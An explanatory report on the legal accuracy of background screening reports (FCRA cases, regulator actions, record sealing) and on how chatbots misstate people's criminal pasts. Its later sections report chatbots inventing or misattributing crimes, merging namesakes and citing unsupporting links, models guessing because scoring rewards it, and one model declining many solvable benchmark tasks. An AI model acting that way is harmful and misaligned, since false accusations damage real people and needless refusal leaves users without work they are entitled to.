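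TransUnion, one of the large credit bureaus, sold a product that compared consumers' names with a list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals kept by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). American businesses generally may not deal with people on the list. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports that the company flagged people as potential matches by name alone. A car salesman refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on the list.

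Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion had sent reports containing the alert to outside businesses for only 1,853 of them. The alerts for the other 6,332 stayed in the company's files. Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion* puts the award at that stage at about $40 million in statutory and punitive damages, or nearly $4,900 per person.

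The Supreme Court reversed, five votes to four. It held that only someone concretely harmed by a violation may seek damages in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The 1,853 met that test on their accuracy claim because sending a false and damaging alert to a business resembles defamation, for which American courts have long allowed people to sue. The 6,332 did not, since no business had received their alerts. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, argued in dissent that the 6,332 had also been harmed. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court was, for the first time, turning away a group of people whom Congress had authorized to sue.

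Like the report in *Erickson*, TransUnion's alert was literally true, because Ramirez's name did resemble one on the list. The Supreme Court still treated the alerts as misleading. A label such as "possible match" therefore doesn't always protect a company, because much depends on what the reader is likely to conclude from it.

Rushing (2024), in *Marco Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc*, extended the standing rule for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland. Fernandez returned from a Navy deployment in 2018 and applied for an apartment. RentGrow, a tenant screening company, flagged anyone whose first and last names were each within one or two characters of a name on the OFAC list. Its report on Fernandez listed one "possible match", a man from Zapopan, Mexico, who was seven years older and had links to a drug trafficking organization.

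The report also recommended rejecting Fernandez because of California criminal records. The landlord rejected him, then approved him two days later after he explained that the records were not his. The property manager testified that she did not know what OFAC was, and nothing suggested that anyone had read the OFAC part of the report. The trial court had allowed Fernandez to represent a class of people with false alerts, but the appeals court set that decision aside because a statement cannot damage someone's reputation unless another person reads and understands it.

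The ruling makes class actions harder to bring, since a court may have to ask what each landlord read. The ruling matters less to someone who lost a home or a job because of a false record, because financial loss is a concrete injury. Fernandez's separate claim about the criminal records was not part of the appeal. The standing rule binds only federal courts. The FCRA also allows people to sue in state courts, some of which have looser standing requirements.

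### Government enforcement

Federal agencies can act even if no injured person sues. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have both brought cases over how companies match records to people. The companies settled these four cases, so no court ruled on whether their procedures were reasonable.

| Year and agency | Company | Alleged fault in matching | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, FTC | InfoTrack | Suggested that applicants might be registered sex offenders when they were not | $1 million penalty, all but $60,000 suspended |
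| 2015, CFPB | General Information Services and an affiliate | No written procedures for common names or nicknames | $10.5 million to consumers and a $2.5 million penalty |
| 2018, FTC | RealPage | Required an exact match only on the last name, with looser matching on other details | $3 million penalty |
| 2019, CFPB | Sterling Infosystems | Used only two identifiers, which left people with common names at higher risk | $6 million to consumers and a $2.5 million penalty |

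Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms 250k Compensatory Damages Award* (2020) compared First Advantage's procedures in *Williams* with those in the CFPB's New York case. CDIA, the trade association, repeated the comparison and identified the CFPB's case as the one against Sterling. The practice that cost First Advantage $1.25 million in one man's lawsuit had therefore also drawn a federal regulator's attention.

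In November 2021, the CFPB issued an advisory opinion, which is a formal statement of how an agency reads a law. In the CFPB's view, a company is not using reasonable procedures if it relies on name-only matching, which means attaching a record to a person solely because the first and last names are the same or similar. The opinion interpreted the 1970 clause for the whole industry and warned companies what to expect from the regulator, but it created no new duty.

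On May 12, 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the opinion along with 66 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted thirteen of the 67 as concerning the FCRA. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the CFPB gave three reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only when this was necessary and reduced the burden on business; it was cutting back its enforcement; and guidance was not binding anyway. It added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that nobody should rely on the documents during its review.

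The withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulations or any court decision. NCLC argues that anyone who finds the documents' reasoning persuasive can still use it, and gives the example of an older FTC commentary on the FCRA that courts still occasionally cite years after its withdrawal. NCLC writes manuals for lawyers who sue on behalf of consumers, so one would expect it to take this view. But the notice supports it on one point, since the CFPB did not criticize any of the 67 interpretations individually. *Smith* and *Williams* both came before the 2021 opinion, so an applicant with a common name can still rely on them.

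Enforcement has changed more than the law. The CFPB said in 2025 that it would leave most enforcement to others. The FTC can still bring cases against screening companies, and state officials can sue under the FCRA. Much of the burden now falls on private plaintiffs, who must find a lawyer and, in federal court, show a concrete injury. The loss of the CFPB's opinion may matter most in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where a company that passes on a name-only match and labels it as one can cite *Erickson*, and plaintiffs no longer have a current CFPB opinion to cite in response.

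## When is a true record incomplete or too old to report?

A background report can mislead a landlord even when every entry is true and concerns the right person. Police did arrest the first Daniel Reyes for theft in 2016, but a report may list the arrest without how the case ended, or list it after the law no longer allows that. True records cause four main problems, and the FCRA deals with them in different ways.

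| Problem | Example | Main federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcome | The report lists Reyes's arrest but not the dismissal | The accuracy clause, and section 1681k for job checks |
| Double entry | The theft case appears twice, once from court data and once from a state database | The accuracy clause |
| Sealed or expunged case | The theft case appears in a report written after the 2021 sealing | The accuracy clause, as the CFPB read it in 2024 |
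| Outdated case | The theft charge appears in a report written after March 2023 | Section 1681c |

A company can fix a missing outcome by adding it, and a duplicate entry by merging the two. But it must leave out a sealed or outdated case, even if it describes the case fairly.

### True statements that mislead

The accuracy clause helps someone whose report omits the outcome of a case only if a true statement can count as inaccurate. Some judges used to rule that it could not. Under their test, called technical accuracy, a company satisfied the clause as long as its report contained no false fact.

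Christopher Twumasi-Ankrah lost his job as an Uber driver after a report of this kind. Ohio's motor vehicle bureau told Checkr, which was checking his background for Uber, that he had been in three accidents. The bureau lists every accident a driver is in, whoever caused it, and Checkr passed the list on without further detail. According to Twumasi-Ankrah's complaint, two of the three accidents were not his fault, and in one of those he was the victim of a hit-and-run. He sent Checkr a court document and a police report, but it refused to change its report. The trial judge dismissed his lawsuit because he had been in all three accidents.

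In the Sixth Circuit's *Christopher Twumasi-Ankrah v. Checkr, Inc* (2020), two of the three appeals judges revived the lawsuit. They held that a report is inaccurate if it is plainly wrong or misleading enough that one would expect it to harm the person. They pointed out that Congress had asked for "maximum possible accuracy", not just accuracy, and that other parts of the FCRA let people dispute incomplete information as well as false information. They also borrowed an example from an earlier case. A report that someone was "involved" in a credit card scam would be true of the scam's victim, but not as accurate as possible.

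Most federal appeals courts now reject technical accuracy as the standard. The Sixth Circuit found that every other appeals court to decide the question had rejected it, although the Eighth Circuit had declined to take a side. The Eleventh Circuit also rejected it later in 2020, in *Erickson*, as Troutman Pepper noted.

Judges still disagree about what a reader would conclude from a true statement. Judge Raymond Kethledge, who voted to revive Twumasi-Ankrah's lawsuit, doubted that the word "accidents" implied fault and thought the complaint was barely adequate. In *Erickson*, the court decided that a clearly labeled name match would not mislead a reasonable reader. An entry showing only Reyes's arrest would be harder to defend than either report, because it leaves out the fact most likely to change a landlord's mind.

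### The CFPB's 2024 opinion

In *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening*, a January 2024 advisory opinion, the CFPB explained how it thought the accuracy clause applied to duplicate entries, missing outcomes and sealed cases. The agency withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with its opinion on name-only matching. The 2024 opinion is still a useful description of what a careful company would do.

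The CFPB wanted companies to avoid double entries by presenting everything about one court case together. Otherwise an arrest and the conviction that followed it could look like two separate crimes. Companies that bought data from several sources had to be especially careful.

The CFPB also expected companies to look for an outcome whenever they reported an arrest, a charge or an eviction filing, and to include any outcome that was available. It did not explain what a company should do if it found none, which is common because many state files lack outcomes. TransUnion's rental screening business accepted a stricter rule in 2023, after the CFPB and FTC accused it of leaving out eviction outcomes. It agreed to adopt procedures for keeping eviction filings without a final outcome out of its reports.

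For sealed and expunged cases, the CFPB suggested that companies gather fresh records for each report or check their stored copies against updated sources. They could also ask courts for lists of expunged cases. Pennsylvania's court administrators regularly produce such lists, and their contracts require bulk buyers of court data to delete the listed cases. The FCRA also requires companies to have procedures to prevent entries they deleted after a dispute from reappearing, so they have to watch for outside suppliers sending the same record again.

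Regulators had made similar demands before 2024. In 2012, the FTC accused HireRight, an employment screening company, of listing the same offense several times and failing to reflect expungements. In 2020, it accused AppFolio, a tenant screening company, of reporting wrong outcomes and duplicate cases. Both companies settled.

The CFPB's argument about sealed cases is the easiest part of the opinion to challenge. The CFPB called it inaccurate to report a sealed case because the case no longer has a public record. That makes sense if a background report describes the current public record, which is roughly what a landlord is paying for. But if the report describes the person's past, sealing the case does not make the report false, because the arrest still happened.

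### A stricter rule for job checks

Employment reports have a rule of their own. Section 1681k, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* (2024), applies when a consumer reporting agency compiles public records that are likely to hurt someone's chances of getting a job. The agency must choose one of two options:

- It can notify the person, at the time it reports the record, that it is doing so, and give the name and address of whoever is receiving the report.
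- It can maintain "strict procedures" to make sure the record is complete and up to date. An arrest, charge, conviction or lawsuit is up to date if the report gives its current status in the public record.

Suppose an employer ran a background check on Reyes in January 2017, and the screening company used a copy of the court data from the previous summer. Its report would list a theft charge as open two months after the court had dismissed it. The report would fail the second option because the public record already showed the dismissal. The company could avoid the strict standard by sending Reyes a notice, but the ordinary accuracy clause would still apply.

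A notice protects Reyes much less than a correct report would. It goes out when the employer gets the report, so the employer may decide before he can reply. Reyes at least learns from the notice who has the information. Section 1681k does not cover tenant reports, so it does not require a landlord's screening company to send him a notice or maintain strict procedures.

### The seven-year limit

Section 1681c of the U.S. Code limits how long a consumer reporting agency can report negative information. Agencies can generally report arrests and civil lawsuits, including eviction cases, for seven years after the date of entry, or until the legal deadline for bringing the case passes, whichever is later. A separate catch-all rule sets a seven-year limit for "any other adverse item", which includes criminal charges.

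Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions, so a company could report the second Daniel Reyes's 2019 burglary conviction for the rest of his life, unless a court sealed it or state law set a limit. The seven-year limits also do not apply to jobs expected to pay $75,000 a year or more, or to loans and life insurance of $150,000 or more. Congress set those amounts in 1996 and has not raised them, so the exception now covers more jobs because wages have risen. Rental applications have no similar exception.

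The catch-all rule does not specify when the seven years begin. Gabriel Moran's case depended on that question. In February 2010, he applied for an apartment in an affordable housing development in California. The development turned him down after The Screening Pros reported a conviction and two dismissed charges from 2006, along with a drug charge from May 2000 that a court had dismissed in March 2004. The drug charge was almost ten years old, but the court had dismissed it less than six years earlier.

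In the Ninth Circuit's *Moran v. The Screening Pros* (2019), two of three judges held that the seven-year reporting period for a criminal charge starts when prosecutors file it. The original 1970 law counted from the disposition, but Congress removed that wording in 1998. The judges also held that a company cannot report just the dismissal after the seven years end because, although a dismissal is favorable or at least neutral, it reveals that there was a charge.

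Judge Andrew Kleinfeld disagreed, arguing that a dismissal often does not mean the defendant was innocent. In California and several other states, a person can plead guilty, complete probation or serve time in jail, and then have the court dismiss the charge as a reward for good behavior. A landlord might reasonably want to know about that. *In Moran, Dissent Sets Up Arguments for Other Circuits to Find Dismissals* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Seyfarth, suggested that courts elsewhere might adopt his view.

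Kleinfeld's point is a good reason to be careful about what "dismissed" means. But his rule would also extend the reporting period for people whose cases prosecutors dropped for lack of evidence. The longer a court took to dismiss a weak case, the longer the charge could be reported. The CFPB sided with the majority in its 2024 opinion, which it later withdrew. Since then, the majority's rule has bound only federal courts in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

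Moran won on the meaning of the law but received nothing under the FCRA. In *Gabriel Moran v. the Screening Pros, LLC* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the company had broken the seven-year limit, but not negligently or willfully, because its reading of the statute had been reasonable in 2010. No appeals court had ruled on the question by then, and the industry had counted the seven years from the dismissal for decades. The only FTC guidance then available also used that date, although it predated the 1998 change.

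This second ruling shows why withdrawing guidance can matter even when the guidance was never binding. A company that follows an agency's published view is hard to sue for damages, and the CFPB warned in 2024 that a company ignoring its opinion risked liability for a willful violation. With that opinion withdrawn, a company outside the Ninth Circuit that counts the reporting period from the dismissal can again argue that the law is unclear.

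Under the *Moran* rule, a company could report Reyes's March 2016 charge until March 2023, regardless of when it was dismissed. Under Kleinfeld's rule, it could have reported the November 2016 dismissal until November 2023. When the landlord consults the chatbot in December 2026, the case is too old for a tenant screening report under either rule.

| Date of the tenant report | What it could include about the theft case |
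|---|---|
| March to November 2016 | The open charge |
| November 2016 to the sealing in 2021 | The charge and its dismissal |
| From the sealing to March 2023 | Nothing, if the CFPB's 2024 reading is right |
| After March 2023 | Nothing, under the *Moran* rule |

### Automatic sealing

Most states let people seal or expunge some misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies if they stay out of trouble for one to ten years, according to NPR's *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (2026). Many people who qualify never apply, so "clean slate" laws require the state to seal eligible records without a request.

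The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for automatic record-sealing laws, lists fourteen states and Washington, D.C., as having them (*State Campaigns*). It counts only laws that provide for automatic sealing of both arrest and misdemeanor records. Pennsylvania passed the first in 2018 and Missouri the most recent in July 2026. Chien (2025) counts any law that requires a state to suppress some records automatically, and puts the total at around half of all states.

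Several of the fourteen states have not started sealing records automatically. *Clean Slate Laws* (McAuliffe, 2026), a screening company's summary, gives start dates of November 2027 for New York and Oklahoma and 2029 for Illinois. Missouri had not set a date by late July, and its law covers only certain drug possession and related nonviolent records. Virginia's system took effect on July 1, 2026. Maine's legislature passed a bill in April, but the governor vetoed it. The federal government still has no standard process for sealing its own arrest and conviction records, as The Clean Slate Initiative points out.

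These laws will greatly increase the number of sealed cases that remain in private databases and old web pages. The Clean Slate Initiative's *States of Clean Slate End of Year Wrap Up* (2025) estimated that more than 18 million people were on a path to having some or all of their records sealed. Waiting periods differ by state and offense, so a company cannot apply one national cutoff. New York will generally seal misdemeanor convictions after three years and eligible felony convictions after eight, while Virginia generally waits seven years for a list of lesser offenses. An entry that was reportable in June may have to be left out of reports in July, even though the company's stored copy has not changed.

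### Why the news story can stay online

Sealing and expungement laws apply mainly to the government. Pacific Standard's *Can a Criminal Record Ever Be Fully Expunged?* describes a New Jersey man who spent five days waiting to see a judge because a court had mailed a summons to his old address. The judge dismissed the charges and offered to expunge the arrest, but websites could lawfully keep their copies of the record.

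The leading case on news stories concerns Lorraine Martin, whom Connecticut police arrested in August 2010. Local news outlets accurately reported her arrest and the drug charges. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the state erased its records. Under Connecticut law, a person in that position is "deemed to have never been arrested" and may say so under oath. The stories stayed online, so Martin sued the publishers for libel and on related grounds.

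Martin lost her case in the Second Circuit. In *Martin v. Hearst* (2015), quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Statute allowing 'erasure' of arrest records doesn't require newspapers to erase news* (2015), the judges held that the Connecticut law gave her a new legal status but could not "convert once-true facts into falsehoods". The police had arrested her, so the stories were still true. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Publishers not liable for internet posting of “erased” arrest records* explains that the law restricts government agencies and the justice system and does not order newspapers to change their archives.

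Martin also argued that the stories were misleading because they left out how her case ended. The judges accepted that a true story can defame someone by omission. They gave the example of a Tennessee newspaper, which reported that a woman had found her husband at another woman's home and shot at them both. The paper left out that several neighbors had been sitting with them and that the shooting was an accident, so readers would have assumed an affair. But the judges saw no false implication in the stories about Martin. They wrote that reasonable readers know that some people who are arrested are innocent and that prosecutors sometimes drop charges.

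In 2024, the CFPB took the opposite view of the same omission, calling it misleading to report an arrest without its dismissal. The two positions are compatible because the legal standards differ. Under libel law, the question is whether a story implied something false, while the FCRA requires the greatest accuracy that reasonable procedures can achieve. A screening company also writes for a customer who has paid for a current record and is about to make a decision about the person it describes.

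*Martin* interprets one state's law, but The Volokh Conspiracy, whose author helped file a brief on the publishers' side, notes that appeals courts in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon have reached similar results. *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling does not discuss the First Amendment, though Goldman believes a law forcing publishers to erase such stories would violate it. European data protection law gives people more control over outdated criminal reports.

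Under the reasoning in *Martin*, a newspaper can keep its 2016 story about Reyes online without adding that the court dismissed the charge. A developer that trains a model on the newspaper's archive may therefore collect the report of the arrest but not the dismissal.

*Martin* does not settle whether a chatbot may repeat such a story. The stories in that case accurately described an arrest when it happened, but a chatbot writes new sentences, and a small change of wording can make them false. For example, "Police arrested Daniel Reyes for theft in 2016" matches the newspaper story, but "Daniel Reyes is facing a theft charge" is false because the court dismissed the charge ten years ago. The judges' assumption about reasonable readers may not apply to chatbots either. Someone reading a news story about an arrest can see its date and knows that the case has only begun, but a landlord who asks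 a chatbot whether an applicant has a criminal record and is told about an arrest may well conclude that the applicant has one.

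## How do language models get people's legal pasts wrong?

Language models make many of the same mistakes as screening companies, along with some that are rare in a records database. They have invented crimes and have identified reporters who covered trials as the criminals. Matching software may attach a stranger's burglary to Daniel Reyes, but it does not make either of those mistakes. The table gives examples of six kinds of error the landlord might see in answers about the first Daniel Reyes, whose theft charge the court dismissed.

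| Error | Possible answer about the first Daniel Reyes |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | "He served six months for arson in 2012", when no such case exists |
| Wrong role | "He took part in a fraud", when he only testified at the trial |
| Merged identities | "He has a burglary conviction from 2019" |
| Outdated status | "He is facing a theft charge" |
| Missing outcome | "Police arrested him for theft in 2016" |
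| Unsupported citation | "He pleaded guilty to theft", with a link to the 2016 arrest story |

### Inventing facts about little-known people

Language models recall facts least reliably about people who rarely appear in their training text, a group that includes most people. A model may still give a precise answer about them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The same weakness can produce false accusations of crime, as when ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen of Norway, had murdered two of his sons.

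The paper traces such errors to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it cannot learn birthdays that way because they follow no pattern. A million other people's birthdays do not help it work out Kalai's, so it has to have seen that particular date.

Counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, because it has learned to write sentences that give birthdays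 and only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person.

In mathematical form, the result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question allows, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's stated probabilities differ from the real frequencies and is usually small in base models. With s = 20%, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the middle two terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18%, less δ. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar bound but did not cover models that answer "I don't know".

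A theft arrest reported in a local story is typical of facts that appear once. The theorem therefore helps explain why a model might invent the charge, the year or the sentence, since each has many possible wrong answers. It doesn't set a minimum error rate for the landlord's question, whether Reyes has a record, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes E equal to 1 and the bound negative. A model could answer that question correctly for most people by always saying "no".

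The result also applies only to base models, which companies train further before release. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid inventing anything by answering from a fixed database and replying "I don't know" to any other question.

### Why models guess

Later training should teach a model to admit when it does not know, but most of the usual tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train a model that always guesses.

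Suppose a model's best guess about someone's criminal sentence has a 30% chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, where a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 90%, the model loses nine points for a mistake, so the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average, and the model would do better to say "I don't know."

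*KierstonBench*, a benchmark set in a simulated Allentown, deducts points for naming the wrong person but not for declining to answer. Semenov and Dorofeev did not tell the models the scoring rules, but the instructions encouraged them to decline when the evidence was too thin. Five of the tasks asked who was behind a shooting, an explosion or an abduction, based on records from the first few minutes afterwards. None of the sixteen models identified the culprit in any of the five. Six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, named the wrong people every time, while the four models in the GPT-6 family declined every time.

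Declining can also leave solvable tasks undone. GPT-6 Luna declined 22 of the 32 tasks in the full test, including several that nearly every other model solved. Each model tried each task only once, and none of the tasks asked about a criminal record, so these results show that models differ in how readily they accuse people, but they don't provide an error rate for legal histories.

### The wrong role in a real case

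A report on a trial may name the judge, the lawyers, the witnesses and the victim as well as the defendant, and it usually includes the reporter's name. A model that mixes up these roles can wrongly identify any of these people as the criminal.

In 2023, constituents told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, that ChatGPT was saying he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had once worked for Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, reports that the chatbot listed him among the guilty in a bribery case at the company covering 1999 to 2004. According to his lawyers, Hood reported the bribes and was never charged. Because the case and Hood's connection to it were real, the answer was more believable than a wholly invented crime would have been.

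In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Germany, wanted to find out how Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, would use the articles on his blog, so he entered his name and location, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and, as an undertaker, exploited grieving women. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these descriptions were of defendants in cases Bernklau had covered. Futurism's *This seriously violates my human dignity* reports that the chatbot also gave his address, phone number and a route to his home.

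Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), suggests that Bernklau's years of court reporting linked his name to the language of those crimes in the training data. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it. Copilot could also search the web, so it may have retrieved Bernklau's articles and misread them. Microsoft responded by adding an automatic reply to questions about Bernklau, which explains that the accusations are false. That reply doesn't protect other court reporters, or the lawyers and judges whose names appear beside crimes they did not commit.

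### Two people with one name

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of a Google AI summary. The summary stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* reports that the convictions seem to belong to a man with a similar name in Newfoundland. The First Nation apologized to MacIsaac. He sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the case on July 29, according to Powless' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

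This looks like the error screening companies make when they match a record to the wrong person, but the summary made the error harder to notice. An ordinary list of search results would probably have shown separate pages about a musician and an offender, with different photographs and hometowns. Once the search engine combined the two into one biography, a reader had little reason to suspect that it described two men.

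In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether models confuse ordinary people with famous namesakes. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 public figures, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". They asked three models for each person's occupation, age group and country, using only the text. When a text gave none of these details, the right answer was that they couldn't be determined.

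GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17% of these cases, the age group in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never made these mistakes with made-up names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered that the text did not include the information. When the text gave a different occupation from the famous person's, all three models used the one in the text.

Models therefore seem most likely to answer from memory when the documents don't address the question. This could matter for an applicant who shares a name with a notorious criminal, because a rental application often contains nothing about crime. The researchers did not test this, since none of their questions concerned criminal records.

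Pressure to answer made the problem worse, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would suggest. A warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators raised Luna's occupation errors from 17% to 25.7%, and the offer of a bonus for specific answers raised them to 29.3%. A one-sentence reminder that the person might merely share a celebrity's name reduced the errors to zero, but it also lowered Luna's accuracy at identifying a person's gender from texts that stated it, from 85.9% to 77.7%.

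In a separate test, Wang and Song gave the models names alone and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered that it recognized a specific person for about 5% of the made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 19.9%. The researchers had screened out names that belonged to anyone notable. A landlord who types in a private person's name could therefore get an answer about someone the model has no information about.

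Names can also mislead a small model that has enough information to tell two people apart. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked models whether pairs of historical records from the Mongol world described the same person. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right 94.4% of the time when it saw only the surrounding facts and 88% of the time when it also saw the names. With names visible, it made 13 mistakes, all of which merged two different people. It had kept ten of those pairs apart when it could not see the names. Four larger models made almost no mistakes. That is encouraging for the best chatbots, but the historical records supplied context that a landlord's question about "Daniel Reyes" does not.

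### Old news and missing outcomes

When a model rewrites an old arrest story in the present tense, a charge that was later dismissed appears to be still open. The page's date can help prevent this, but only if the model checks it and then searches for what happened next.

The outcome of a criminal case is easy to miss in court files. For *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) collected 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city. Half of the cases had at least seven court proceedings, and one had 61. Clerks recorded what happened in free-text notes. The researchers sorted these events into twenty types, such as postponements, bail decisions and pleas, and found that only about one in eight ended a case. This is not the exact share for the court, because they deliberately included more cases with rare outcomes. A summary that draws on a few entries from a long docket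 can easily report the charge without the outcome.

Retrieval software can cause the same omission, because it often passes only parts of a document to the model. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for signs that a bank's customer is involved in crime. The system splits each page into passages of up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the model the passages most relevant to a question, such as how negatively the person is described. If a long article reports an arrest near the top and a dismissal at the end, the software may select the passage about the arrest and leave out the one about the dismissal.

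Language models can get facts wrong even when they have the right document. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) used the model GPT-5.6 Terra to extract facts from 200 Slovak drink-driving verdicts. They compared its answers with a reference set that law students had prepared and another reader had checked. For facts that fell into categories, such as the type of vehicle or the substance used, the model was right 52% of the time, and 70% of the time after the researchers rewrote the instructions.

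Accuracy on driver's license status rose from 28% to 66%, one of the largest gains. Many verdicts did not mention the license, so the instructions had to specify whether to treat it as valid in those cases. A model needs a similar rule for a docket that lists no outcome, and "pending" would be a poor default for a ten-year-old case.

Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on its answer. Knap and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On license status, two runs of the same model agreed with each other at 0.90, but the model agreed with the reference answers at only 0.51, so it was making many of the same mistakes each time.

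Narrow questions with fixed answer formats worked much better. In another 200 verdicts, about people who drove despite a ban, the model's agreement with the reference answers was above 0.9 on seven of eleven items, including the dates. But agreement was only 0.08 on the item for any additional traffic violation, mainly because the model often left the violation out.

These tests used the model's lowest reasoning setting, and the passages described offenses rather than how cases ended. *What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that Gemini Flash 2.0 could locate the passage describing the crime in about 90% of Slovak verdicts. Neither result applies directly to American dockets, but together they suggest that models can find the right passage more easily than they can interpret what it leaves out.

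### Links that do not support the claim

A link beside an accusation makes it look as though someone has checked the claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene, an author who is suing Google, alleges that an AI summary cited Wikipedia for a life sentence that the article did not mention. This can happen, for example, when the model takes a claim from memory or from one search result and links to a different page on the same subject.

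Checking whether a claim is true may not reveal that it is about the wrong person. Wang and Song found that 98.6% of the unsupported details GPT-5.6 Luna supplied were correct for the famous person, although the text was about someone else. Likewise, anyone who looks up "Daniel Reyes" and "burglary" will find a real conviction. To catch the mistake, a checker has to verify that the linked page contains the claim and is about the same man.

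### How much does looking things up help?

Models make far fewer mistakes about people when they are given reliable text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested several models on 2,925 questions about scientists, with search and other tools turned off. Each question gave an ambiguous description and two candidate names, so the model had to recall the fact that distinguished them. It then repeated the questions with a profile of each scientist in the prompt.

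| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Claude, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 10.6% | 0% |
| Gemini, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% |
| GPT, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% |

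Extra reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot but made little difference to Gemini or GPT, while the profiles nearly eliminated errors for every model. *ADAM* (2025) also found that retrieving facts from a database of biographies before the model answered improved accuracy, most of all for lesser-known people.

These results show how well search could work if it always found the right page, because the researchers in the scientist test supplied the correct profiles. A live search for Daniel Reyes may return pages about his namesake and nothing on how his own case ended. Scientists with published profiles are also much easier to look up than most rental applicants.

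Nobody appears to have measured how accurately chatbots answer questions about people's criminal histories. Such a study would need to compare chatbots' answers about a sample of ordinary people, including some with no record, with court files. The closest published test is by Chernakov and colleagues, whose system runs a live web search on each person and then gives them a risk score from 0 to 1. Across three models, average scores ranged from 0.015 to 0.029 for well-published computer scientists and from 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions.

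Those averages show that the system can separate two very different groups, but not how many innocent people it would wrongly flag. An average of 0.02 could mean that every scientist scored 0.02, or that two in every hundred scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The system's identity test is also weak. It uses the model's stated confidence that a page describes "a person named" followed by the customer's name, so a page about the wrong Daniel Reyes would pass.

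### What a 1% error rate would mean

Even without a measured error rate, we can work out what an assumed rate would lead to. Suppose people ask a chatbot about a million individuals, 10% of whom have a conviction. Suppose also that the chatbot finds 80% of the real convictions and wrongly reports one for 1% of the people who have none.

| | People with a conviction | People without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
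| Chatbot reports a conviction | 80,000 | 9,000 | 89,000 |
| Chatbot reports none | 20,000 | 891,000 | 911,000 |
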